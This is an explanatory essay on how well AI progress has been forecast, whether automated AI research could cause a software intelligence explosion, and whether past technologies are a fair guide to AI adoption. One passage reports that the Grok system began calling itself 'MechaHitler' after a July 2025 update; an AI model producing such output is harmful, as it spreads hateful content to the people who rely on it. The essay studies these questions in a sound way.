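Some benchmarks now go from nearly impossible to nearly solved between one annual survey and the next. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), the best system scored about 5% when the test came out in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% fourteen months later. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch AI, which runs the test, corrected and shortened the problem set in between. Scores also rose quickly on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive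 environments that people can always solve. The best AI score was 0.5% at its release in March 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the standard set-up, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026).

### Forecasts that came close

Other forecasters did much better on benchmarks over a single year. Around the end of 2024, 421 people answered a survey about AI in 2025, and Epoch AI published the results in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Most respondents with AI experience were early in their careers, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

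| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
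| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Epoch AI judges that the forecasters were mostly right about benchmarks. That is a little generous, because Epoch first reported the OSWorld result as 66.3% and later raised it, which made the forecast look worse. The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact, but OpenAI's new o3 model had raised the FrontierMath score to 24% around the time of the survey, so forecasters who knew about it had a better starting point.

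The forecasters were less accurate about what happened outside the tests. They underestimated revenue by nearly half, even though they were unusually bullish about AI, and they expected public concern to grow far more than it did. OpenAI raised its own rating of the risk that its models could help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, which the forecasters had given a 30% chance. They correctly expected higher ratings for cybersecurity and for models' ability to act on their own.

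A more ambitious forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It describes AI companies automating their own coding and then reaching superintelligence during 2027. Early in 2026, the project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the scenario's measurable predictions for 2025 with events and found that, overall, progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. That summer, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the figure to about 75%, with a range of 70% to 90%.

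The change from 65% to 75% doesn't show that AI sped up, because the project dropped some old predictions before the second grading. The result also depends on the averaging method. In early 2026 the individual predictions averaged 75%, but 7 of the 15 concerned computing power, so the project averaged by category instead and got 65%. The project also graded its own predictions. Still, progress at 75% of the predicted pace is a small error for a forecast of this kind. At that pace, an event predicted to be twelve months away would arrive after sixteen, if the prediction were otherwise right.

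The scenario's written predictions were of mixed accuracy. The project correctly predicted that coding agents would be useful but unreliable. It expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but by early 2026 the gap was two months at most. It also expected the Chinese government to merge its country's AI projects by mid-2026, and there is no sign that it has. The forecasters moved their predicted dates for automated coding later during 2025, then slightly earlier in 2026.

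Others who have graded detailed AI forecasts also report errors of timing. The State of AI Report, which has published and graded yearly predictions since 2018, concludes that its misses were more often about timing than direction. In 2023 it predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model. It marked that prediction wrong a year later, but it has since come true. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) reviews *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay that predicted general AI by 2027. It rates three of the essay's eight main predictions as on track, four as still open or too early to grade, and one as clearly wrong, the prediction that openly released models would fade.

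### The trend in task length

Many forecasters extrapolate from the time horizons published by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates how long each software task takes a skilled person and runs AI models on the same tasks. A model's 50% horizon is the length of task it is expected to complete half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a 50% horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR later corrected its method, which lowered some recent values by up to 20%. In May 2026 it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

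The speed of the trend depends on the starting date. In METR's January figures, the horizon doubled about every 196 days measured from 2019, every 131 days from 2023, and every 89 days from 2024. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute estimated that the horizon at an 80% success rate was doubling every 4.2 months. It also found that the newest models were ahead of the trend on its own cybersecurity tasks.

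These differences add up within a few years. In two years, a one-hour horizon grows to about 11 hours if it doubles every seven months, and to 64 hours if it doubles every four months. The previous section described how forecasters who have only a short history to work from can misjudge the rate of change. METR's series is harder still to forecast because the rate itself seems to have risen.

Even forecasts for the same year have fallen behind. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long the 80% horizon would be by the end of the year. It was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, METR estimated Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at 3.1 hours. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) recounts that the forecaster who writes the blog Planned Obsolescence predicted the 50% horizon for 2026 in January, and by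 early March already thought the figure clearly too low.

The panel's longer forecast implies a sharp slowdown. Its median expert gave an even chance that the 80% horizon would reach eight hours by 2030, while superforecasters said 2028. If the horizon kept doubling every 4.2 months from the Mythos result, it would reach eight hours around the end of October 2026. The experts may be right, since trends do slow, but their recent record of predicting slowdowns in AI is poor.

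### Which methods did best

Combining forecasts has worked better than relying on individuals. In the 2022 tournament, taking the median of the participants' answers improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. That is roughly the difference between an average participant and one who beats five in six of the others. The Metaculus crowd also matched or beat everyone Steinhardt compared it with. But a median can't correct an error that most people share, and most people in these studies expected too little progress.

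Across all 38 questions in the tournament, individual forecasters did not beat a rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. The median forecasts may have beaten the no-change rule, but they did not beat the trend rule. The choice of questions favored both rules, because many concerned rare events that did not occur or quantities that moved slowly. Still, ignoring the trend can make AI forecasts less accurate too. Epoch AI read the explanations behind the low forecasts for Cybench and found that some people had not extended the existing scores, reasoning instead that the test was hard. Others had expected companies not to publish high scores on hacking tests.

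Extrapolation fails when growth speeds up, as it did for revenue. Many forecasters assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure, but even tripling the true figure of about $6.4 billion would have produced $19 billion, well short of the actual $30.4 billion.

It also fails when the forecaster measures the wrong trend. Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI timelines, built an influential model that predicted when advanced AI would arrive, partly from growth in spending, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms. According to a review by the writer Scott Alexander, quoted in a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's grading, the model was close on spending and the price of computing but assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, when the true rate was about 200%. Cotra had relied mainly on a study of an old image-recognition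 task, where researchers had already made most of the easy gains.

Expert judgement has the most uneven record. In the tournament, specialists gave the AI results that occurred more than twice the probability that superforecasters did, but the two groups were about equally accurate over all the questions. Steinhardt had earlier found AI researchers too pessimistic about progress in hallway conversation, and suspects that they do better when they have to write down numbers and can win money. Experts may also hear about new results sooner. No group has yet shown skill at predicting when human-level AI will arrive.

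A good record of forecasting AI test scores does not show whose warnings about AI deserve the most trust. In the tournament, people's accuracy on short-term questions had almost no relation to how likely they thought a catastrophe was by 2100. In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected machines to outdo human workers by 2030 were about as accurate for 2025 as those who expected it later. Both sides of the debate about AI's dangers include good short-term forecasters, so the results so far can't settle it.

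### Why a full score says little about harm

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score close to the maximum. It can then no longer be used to tell which system is better or to measure how much the next one improves. MATH scores could still surprise forecasters in 2022, but there is little room for surprise on a test where every system already scores 98%. Saturation is weak evidence of danger and no evidence of safety, because a system's abilities may far exceed what the test can measure.

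A benchmark score also depends on details that have little to do with what a system could do in the world. When the ARC Prize Foundation ran GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with different software on the same day, the model scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory. Tests can be faulty as well. Epoch AI was puzzled that scores on SWE-bench Verified stopped near 81% in 2025 and doubted that errors in the questions were to blame. OpenAI then examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59% had tests that rejected correct solutions, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. Those problems make up about 16% of the whole set, enough to explain much of the shortfall.

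Even a sound benchmark leaves out most of what has to happen before anyone suffers harm. Epoch AI notes that the tasks in RE-Bench are clean and give quick feedback, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many tasks at once. A high score on Cybench shows that a model can find security weaknesses in a contest setting, but not that it has caused harm.

The best forecasts of AI so far have concerned short, cheap tests with clear answers, and those tests are running out. Greg Burnham argued in a May 2026 newsletter, listed in Epoch AI's *AI in math*, that new reasoning benchmarks will have to give up at least one convenience of older ones, such as short tasks, easy grading or questions that human experts still answer better than AI. Longer tasks that are harder to grade may be closer to the conditions in which AI could do harm, but they will produce fewer and less certain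 results, making trends harder to extend.

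## Can AI research speed itself up?

Forecasts that extend a trend fail when the trend changes, and AI itself is the most likely cause of a change in the trend of AI progress, once it does enough of the research. AI already does part of that work, but economists who have modelled the effect think it is still too weak to keep progress accelerating without ever more chips and staff. Whether the effect would be strong enough if AI did all the research depends on a quantity that current estimates put close to the required threshold, with wide uncertainty in both directions.

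### How the loop works

A company that makes its AI software twice as efficient can run twice as many AI systems on the same chips. If those systems can do research, the company has doubled its research staff without hiring anyone. The larger staff finds further improvements, which let the chips run still more systems. Chan, Winter and colleagues focus on software because a company can put an improved model to work on research almost at once, while better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction.

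Researchers find the easy improvements first, which works against this speedup. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from Forethought, a group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, illustrates both effects with a toy model. One automated researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, two researchers need three months to write them. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress continues, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

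If the second and third doublings instead require only 3 and 4.5 papers, they take 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and later doublings are faster still. In this model, efficiency becomes infinite after eight months, which is impossible, so the model must stop being accurate before then.

The workforce doubles each time, so progress speeds up if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before, and slows down if it takes more. Researchers express this with the returns to research effort, written r, which is how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Once AI does all of the research on a fixed stock of chips, r gives the length of each doubling:

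1. To double efficiency, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r).
2. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before.
3. Twice as many automated researchers are available to do that work.
4. So each doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the one before.

The table works this out for a first doubling of four months. A thousandfold gain is ten doublings.

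| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time until the pace is ten times faster | Time to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | never | about 18 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | never | 40 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 33 months | 25 months |
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 17 months | 17 months |
| 1.9 | 0.72 | 13 months | 14 months |

If r is 1.5, the second doubling takes just over three months and the tenth takes two weeks. Software would improve a thousandfold before people could finish a safeguard that takes eighteen months to build. That improvement would take about a year longer if r were 1.2 than if it were 1.9, which would give people much more time to prepare.

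Progress could be fast even if r were below 1, because the first doubling might take very little time. In one of Forethought's examples, the first doubling under full automation takes a month and r is 0.7. Software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year before progress slows much.

The first doubling could be that short because the automated workforce might be enormous. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a researcher a working day. That is the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for error. The estimate assumes that AI systems as good as expert researchers will cost no more to run than today's systems. Forethought warns that the first such systems might need thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's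 thought, in which case ten million of them would do the work of a few thousand people.

r cannot stay above 1 forever, because software on a fixed set of chips must have some maximum efficiency, and r falls towards zero as researchers approach it. Nobody knows how far above human ability that limit is.

### Do ideas get harder to find too quickly?

Researchers can estimate r before AI does all the research by using data on human researchers. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, compared how fast AI software improved with how fast the number of people publishing in the field grew. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, lists their results alongside other estimates, including one for computer chess by Erdil and colleagues and a new one based mainly on how cheaply companies can run their models. The ranges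 are 90% or 95% intervals.

| Basis of the estimate | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models, training | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Language models, mainly the cost of running them | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Only the third range lies wholly above 1. Chan and colleagues use the central estimates from Ho and Whitfill's three subfields, which run from 1.2 to 1.9, to calculate that under full automation the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half.

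That calculation depends on more than r. Their Supplementary Materials define r as λ divided by β, where λ measures how much faster research goes when more researchers work at once and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The average values are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so r is about 1.4. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the last, because 2^−(λ − β) is about 0.76. Starting from a doubling time of four and a half months, the pace passes ten times today's after about 17 months.

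The formula behind the first table gives 82% for the same r because it assumes that λ is 1, meaning that doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. With a λ of 1.40, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. This is hard to reconcile with Chan and colleagues' own point that researchers duplicate one another's work, and growth economists usually assume that λ is at most 1. If r stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months with a λ of 1 and about 44 months with a λ of 0.5, instead of 17. So r determines whether progress accelerates, but a forecaster also needs λ to estimate how soon.

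A more serious problem is that all these estimates come from years when companies' use of computing power was growing rapidly. Some improvements only help at large scale. Tadepalli cites a study of the 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023, which attributes a factor of 2,700 to such improvements, leaving a factor of only 2.6 that did not depend on scale. If computing power had stayed fixed, researchers might have run out of good ideas much sooner. Forethought put r at 1 to 4 on the historical record, counting gains that the studies leave out. To allow for fixed hardware, it lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2, which includes the tipping point.

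Other errors could mean that r is higher than estimated. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, such as fine-tuning or better software for using tools. They also treat a better researcher as equivalent to several ordinary ones. Tadepalli objects that by this logic, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If talent matters more than numbers, smarter AI systems could speed up research more than estimated, while a larger number of mediocre systems would speed it up less.

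The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that claims of explosive growth in machine intelligence rest on poorly supported assumptions. He expects ideas to get harder to find and bottlenecks to appear. He also notes that huge increases in computing power have often produced only modest, steady gains in performance at tasks such as chess. A thousandfold gain in efficiency might therefore make systems only somewhat better.

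This is a strong objection to Good's original idea of machines far more intelligent than any human. It is weaker against the growth models, which need only more automated researchers, not cleverer ones. Ord observes that such models describe an explosion of efficiency or labour, not of intelligence. He regards them as something like a lower bound, because developers could also make their systems smarter. Still, forecasts of an explosion in the amount of AI research do not by themselves establish that superhuman systems will follow.

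### Can thinking replace experiments?

AI researchers need chips to test ideas as well as to run models. If the number of automated researchers grows a thousandfold while the number of chips stays the same, each researcher gets a thousandth as many chips for experiments as before. How much this matters depends on how well more careful thinking can make up for fewer tests.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. When σ is above 1, a plentiful input can largely replace a scarce one. When σ is near 0, more of one input is useless without more of the other, like flour and eggs in a recipe. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ for computing power and research labour at leading AI companies. In their baseline model the two were strong substitutes, so a shortage of computing power would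 not stop an intelligence explosion. When they assumed instead that useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the biggest training runs, σ was about 0, and an explosion would stall without more chips. The data on computing power and wages were too limited to show which model is right.

Even a modest limit on how well AI thinking can substitute for experiments puts a ceiling on how much AI can speed up software progress. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* describes a standard formula with a parameter ρ, equal to 1 − 1/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between inputs. The lower ρ is, the more the inputs depend on each other. With ρ at −0.2, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI would speed up software progress only about thirtyfold. The ceiling is very sensitive to ρ: if thinking and experiments carry equal weight in the formula,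 it is about a thousandfold at −0.1 and threefold at −0.6. A thirtyfold speed-up would still fit a year of software progress into twelve days, while a threefold one might leave institutions time to adapt.

Some people doubt that the formula fits AI research at all, because the ratio of computing power to researchers has changed by orders of magnitude over the field's history and a strict bottleneck should have appeared by now. This argument is weaker if the scarce input is experiments near the largest current scale, since researchers have never had many of those.

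Forethought lists ways around a shortage of chips. More efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and AI researchers could design experiments better, catch bugs before running them and stop failures early. They could also extrapolate from small tests, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. But if companies use every gain in efficiency to train larger models, those gains won't let them run more experiments at the largest scale. Chan and colleagues think the evidence on this question is mixed and that only more data will settle it.

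Growth in computing power also contributes to AI progress in a way that r leaves out. The simulations in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assume that half of recent AI progress came from using more computing power. On that assumption, if the supply of chips stopped growing, software progress would have to be twice as fast to maintain today's overall pace.

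Data could be a bottleneck too. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even today's pace of progress after 2028. Developers increasingly have models generate their own attempts at a problem and learn from which ones succeed. This works well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an answer quickly. AI research is similar because an agent can change code and see whether training gets faster. In biology, checking an answer may require a slow and costly laboratory experiment.

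An explosion in AI abilities could be confined to a few fields. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the narrow abilities that help AI to improve algorithms from the broad abilities that affect the rest of the economy. Self-improvement requires only the narrow ones. AI might therefore improve rapidly at optimising code, mathematics and other work that is easy to check, while its usefulness elsewhere grew at the old rate. Forecasters would then have much less time to foresee harms in computer security than in, say, medicine.

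### What if AI cannot do every task?

The formula for r assumes that AI does all of the research. If people still have to do some essential tasks, those tasks limit total output. A company that automates half of its research tasks can move its staff to the other half, but if no task can substitute for another, even unlimited AI will only double output. Automating 90% of the tasks would raise output tenfold.

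The limits are looser if companies can make up for a shortfall in one task by doing more of another. Tadepalli sets σ, the elasticity of substitution between research tasks, at 0.61, the value in Epoch AI's economic model. At that value, unlimited AI labour could raise output about sixfold with half of the tasks automated, and more than 300-fold with 90% automated. Most of the gain therefore comes from the later tasks, but an explosion does not require automating all of them, provided that the share left to people shrinks fast enough.

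In Tadepalli's model, AI systems must both become more efficient at the tasks they can already do and quickly take over the remaining tasks. If only efficiency improves, people become the bottleneck. If only the range of tasks grows, the same chips are spread across more tasks, and the total supply of AI labour does not grow.

Tadepalli used the growth of METR's time horizons to estimate how quickly AI takes over tasks, assuming that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none longer. Given the lengths of 96 tasks in METR's test, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still do. That gives a central estimate of 3.45 for the returns on automating tasks, where anything above 1 is enough. The matching estimate for efficiency is 1.07.

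Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, each with different plausible values for the inputs. The efficiency condition held in 56% of them, the automation condition in 85%, and both in 49%. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion, because it is only a share of simulations whose inputs come from noisy historical estimates.

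The high score for automation is less convincing. METR's tasks are mostly software and research work with clear results, and the hardest parts of research may be hard for reasons other than how long they take. A researcher might choose a promising question in an hour, after twenty years of learning which questions tend to fail. The model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, and including it could make an explosion much less likely than in the simulations.

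Some bottlenecks may limit progress to short bursts. Suppose half of the computation used to train a model comes from a step that AI can improve and half from a step it cannot. Even if AI eliminated the first half, total efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind because AI will almost certainly be better at improving some parts of training than others. At first, such a spurt would look much like an explosion.

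Chan and colleagues also cite a model by Davidson and other economists in which sufficiently fast automation overcomes such bottlenecks. The model covers research on both chips and software, so it does not show that software alone would be enough. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* is more sceptical. It predicts that AI will become reliable at a great many tasks it now does badly, but that engineers will still work under largely the same constraints. It expects broad gains without a radical change in any single field.

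### How short can a cycle get?

Some steps in research take a long time however many researchers work on them. Training a leading model can take three months or more. If r is 1.5 and software's first doubling takes four months, each doubling from the third onward takes less than three months, and the tenth takes two weeks. Progress could follow that curve only if most improvements no longer required a new training run, or if training runs became much shorter.

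Developers can improve an existing model with extra training or better tools, without training a new one from scratch. They can also use efficiency gains to shorten training. In Forethought's example, a company with a thirtyfold gain in training efficiency could make its training run three times shorter and still use ten times more effective computing power. Finishing early would matter much more during an intelligence explosion than it does now, since a model might be out of date within weeks. Forethought therefore expects long training runs to delay an explosion but not prevent it. Chan and colleagues find no direct evidence either way.

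The generation time is the length of one cycle, from one AI system to the better system it helps to build. Ord shows that if the generation time has a fixed minimum, progress cannot become infinite in a finite time, however much each generation improves on the last. The growth models reach infinity because of an unstated assumption that the generation time shrinks towards zero.

Ord also finds a kind of growth that the usual equations leave out. It is faster than exponential, so each doubling takes less time than the last, but the curve never becomes vertical. Forecasters who expect either steady growth or a sudden singularity could misread such a curve for a long time.

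A minimum cycle would help people foresee harms in only one way. With a new generation every three months, a company or regulator could test each system before that system started building its successor. But larger jumps between models would still make each test a poorer guide to the next system.

### What the companies report

Companies now measure how much of their own research AI does, and the figures have risen quickly. Anthropic reports the share of its code that Claude writes, and also that lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, because AI can write long programs that a good engineer would have kept short or not written.

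Anthropic's figure for work that Claude "leads" is more relevant to the question. The company divided its work on building models into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and rated how far AI had automated it. The share that Claude carried out with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1% early in 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and Tadepalli notes that it published only the totals, not the list of tasks or individual ratings. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the remaining 74% is ordinary work that AI will soon take over or the hard part of research.

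The estimates of speedup are also self-reported. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey in which technical workers thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic's own report on Claude Mythos Preview, which gives a figure of roughly four times. They find the size of these gains hard to interpret but the upward trend clear. A researcher who writes code four times as fast does not necessarily make discoveries four times as fast, because experiments still take time to run.

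Cunningham and colleagues use such reports to test whether the loop can already sustain itself. They measure AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. By their figures, tripling the efficiency of algorithms adds about seven points to the index. Efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year. For progress to sustain itself, those seven points must therefore triple research effort, which requires each point to raise research productivity by about 15%.

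They estimate that the actual gain since coding agents appeared is 9% a point. At that rate, seven points would nearly double research effort instead of tripling it, and progress would gradually slow if the companies stopped adding chips and staff. They stress that the calculation is very rough and that the gain per point has been increasing. The balance could also shift quickly, since OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months.

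Direct tests of AI as a researcher give mixed results. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems have outperformed human experts on one safety research problem and, in some settings, at predicting which research ideas will work. One automated system produced a paper that passed peer review at a conference workshop, where standards can be lower than at the main conference. But GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

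Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) tried something closer to real research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on unpublished research questions and did all of the engineering, but the researchers behind the questions rejected both results. Two cases are too few to measure a success rate, but they suggest that a company could automate nearly all of its coding and still depend on people to judge what is worth finding out.

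The writer Ramez Naam makes a related criticism in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026). He reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, but they should be improving faster than before if AI were already speeding up research a great deal. Flat results on one company's tasks can't rule out a later acceleration, though, because the models predict little effect until AI does most of the research work.

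### What would settle the question

The value of r can be estimated from past data by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli estimates that the computing power needed for a given result falls about 2.5-fold a year while research staff grows about 2.4-fold. These rates give an r of 1.07, and slightly faster staff growth would bring it below 1.

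Efficiency growth is by far the more uncertain of the two. Tadepalli combined four estimates of it, ranging from about 1.1-fold to 3.2-fold a year. The lowest counts only gains that do not depend on scale, and the highest is based on the falling price of running openly available models that reach a fixed score on science questions. Used alone, the lowest would put r at about 0.1 and the highest at about 1.4. In the simulations, knowing the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all the other inputs would remove only 24%.

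The most useful measurement would therefore be how much less computing power the newest models need each year to do the same work equally well, excluding savings from cheaper chips and price cuts. Only the companies can measure this for their best systems. Cunningham and colleagues also ask them to publish how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research, and what share of their technical advances AI produced. Almost no public data exists on how much companies spend on running AI for research.

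Better records would still cover a period when the number of chips was growing. Ho and Whitfill argue that the historical data are less reliable than most people in the debate realise and that experiments are the best way forward. A company could randomly give some teams more researchers and others more computing power, and see which teams made more progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest cutting the cost by using AI labour in place of extra staff. A company could also ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both, which would cost even less.

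The teams with more researchers and the same chips would come closest to the conditions of a software explosion. If the extra researchers barely sped up progress, experiments would be the bottleneck and the high estimates of r would be wrong. If progress rose nearly in proportion to the number of researchers, the main remaining question would be how quickly the easy ideas run out, which a trial of a few months could not answer.

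## Are past technologies a fair comparison for AI?

Nobody has yet run the experiments that would show whether AI can keep speeding up its own research, so forecasters have to decide how far to trust the history of other technologies. That history is a good guide to how quickly most firms and public bodies will adopt AI, but a poor guide to AI's capabilities if people stop doing most of the research. Even the best-known defenders of the comparison accept that they are more likely to be wrong in that case.

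### Why AI might follow the usual pattern

In *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will change society as electricity and the internet did, over decades and through the choices of people and organisations. They count both as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. They also mean the word as advice, because they think people can and should keep AI under control as a tool.

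Their argument separates three steps that popular accounts tend to treat as one. Researchers invent methods, such as the large language model. Companies turn methods into applications, such as a coding assistant. People and organisations then adopt the applications and rearrange their work around them, a process called diffusion. Each step has its own speed limits, so a sudden advance in methods does not produce a sudden change in the economy.

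Electrification is their main precedent. Factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with electric power but left the rest of the factory as it was, and gained little. The large gains came only after they realised that electricity could deliver power wherever they needed it, and rebuilt their factories around the production line. They also had to train, hire and manage workers differently. All this took nearly 40 years from the opening of Edison's first central power station.

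Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to meet similar obstacles, especially where mistakes have serious consequences. The health software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the signals it had learned to use was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Self-driving cars and the chess program AlphaZero both improved through a loop in which better performance produced better data, which improved performance further. AlphaZero taught itself chess in a few hours, but the cars took more than two decades because developers could not safely let them make millions of mistakes on real roads. Organisations also have a great deal of unwritten knowledge, which an AI system may have to learn separately in each one.

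AI's own record offers some support. About ten years ago, Hinton predicted that radiologists would be all but extinct within five years, but their number has grown, and many use AI enthusiastically. Narayanan gave this example in a July 2026 keynote to machine-learning researchers, published by AI as Normal Technology under the title *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He also noted that machine translation came close to human quality nearly a decade ago, while translator employment has stayed roughly stable.

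### How fast is AI spreading?

*Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) compares answers to the same Census Bureau question over time and reports that the share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. If the share keeps rising by half a percentage point a month, half of US firms will use AI by about 2031. Adoption often speeds up after a slow start, so they could reach that point sooner. But these figures include firms that have tried AI for only one task, and far fewer firms have reorganised around it.

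The gap between what AI can do and how much it is used is clearest in software, because programmers adopted AI early. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, September 2026).

Narayanan's keynote suggests why. He divides a software engineer's work into deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering a product that the engineer is accountable for. He estimates that coding was only about a third of the work before AI. If coding became 2.8 times as fast and nothing else changed, the whole job would take 79% as long, and output would rise by about 27%. If coding became instant, output would rise by 50%. The 27% figure is close to the 30% that Demirer and colleagues measured, but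 the match may be partly luck, since coding activity is not the same thing as coding speed and the one-third is a rough estimate.

Unreliability also slows the adoption of AI. An AI agent that completes 70% of its tasks may succeed on the same 70% every time, so a company can safely give it those tasks. Or it may fail unpredictably three times in ten on any task, which makes it nearly useless for unsupervised work. Most tests give the same score in both cases. Narayanan's team measured accuracy and reliability separately in models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose steeply, while reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points.

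These figures support the claim that the economy will absorb AI slowly. They are less relevant to the harms that one careless or hostile user could cause.

### Who sets the pace?

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), by the AI Futures Project, which also wrote *AI 2027*, argues that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay studies the most cautious users, such as hospitals and courts, when the most aggressive ones will determine how fast AI spreads. Its example is Grok, the AI system built into the social media site X, which began calling itself "MechaHitler" after an update in July 2025. X took it down briefly, and then millions of people went back to asking it factual questions.

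The project also argues that people can use general-purpose AI without waiting for their institutions to adopt it. A hospital has to buy a sepsis tool, connect it to its records and train its staff, whereas a doctor can just open ChatGPT. The project cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

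Narayanan and Kapoor replied in September 2025, in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, that the surveys lump together very different uses. In an American Medical Association survey, a majority of doctors used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. Almost a year after the release of ChatGPT's more powerful "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day.

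Narayanan and Kapoor have the stronger argument about the average user. A widely quoted study found that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. They concede that one old delay has gone. When the internet arrived, people waited years for affordable computers and faster connections, and they learned along the way. Now a new AI capability can reach hundreds of millions of people on the day of its release. They think this has made diffusion only slightly faster, because people's habits still change slowly. But those years of waiting also gave people time to discover what could go wrong while few of them were exposed to it.

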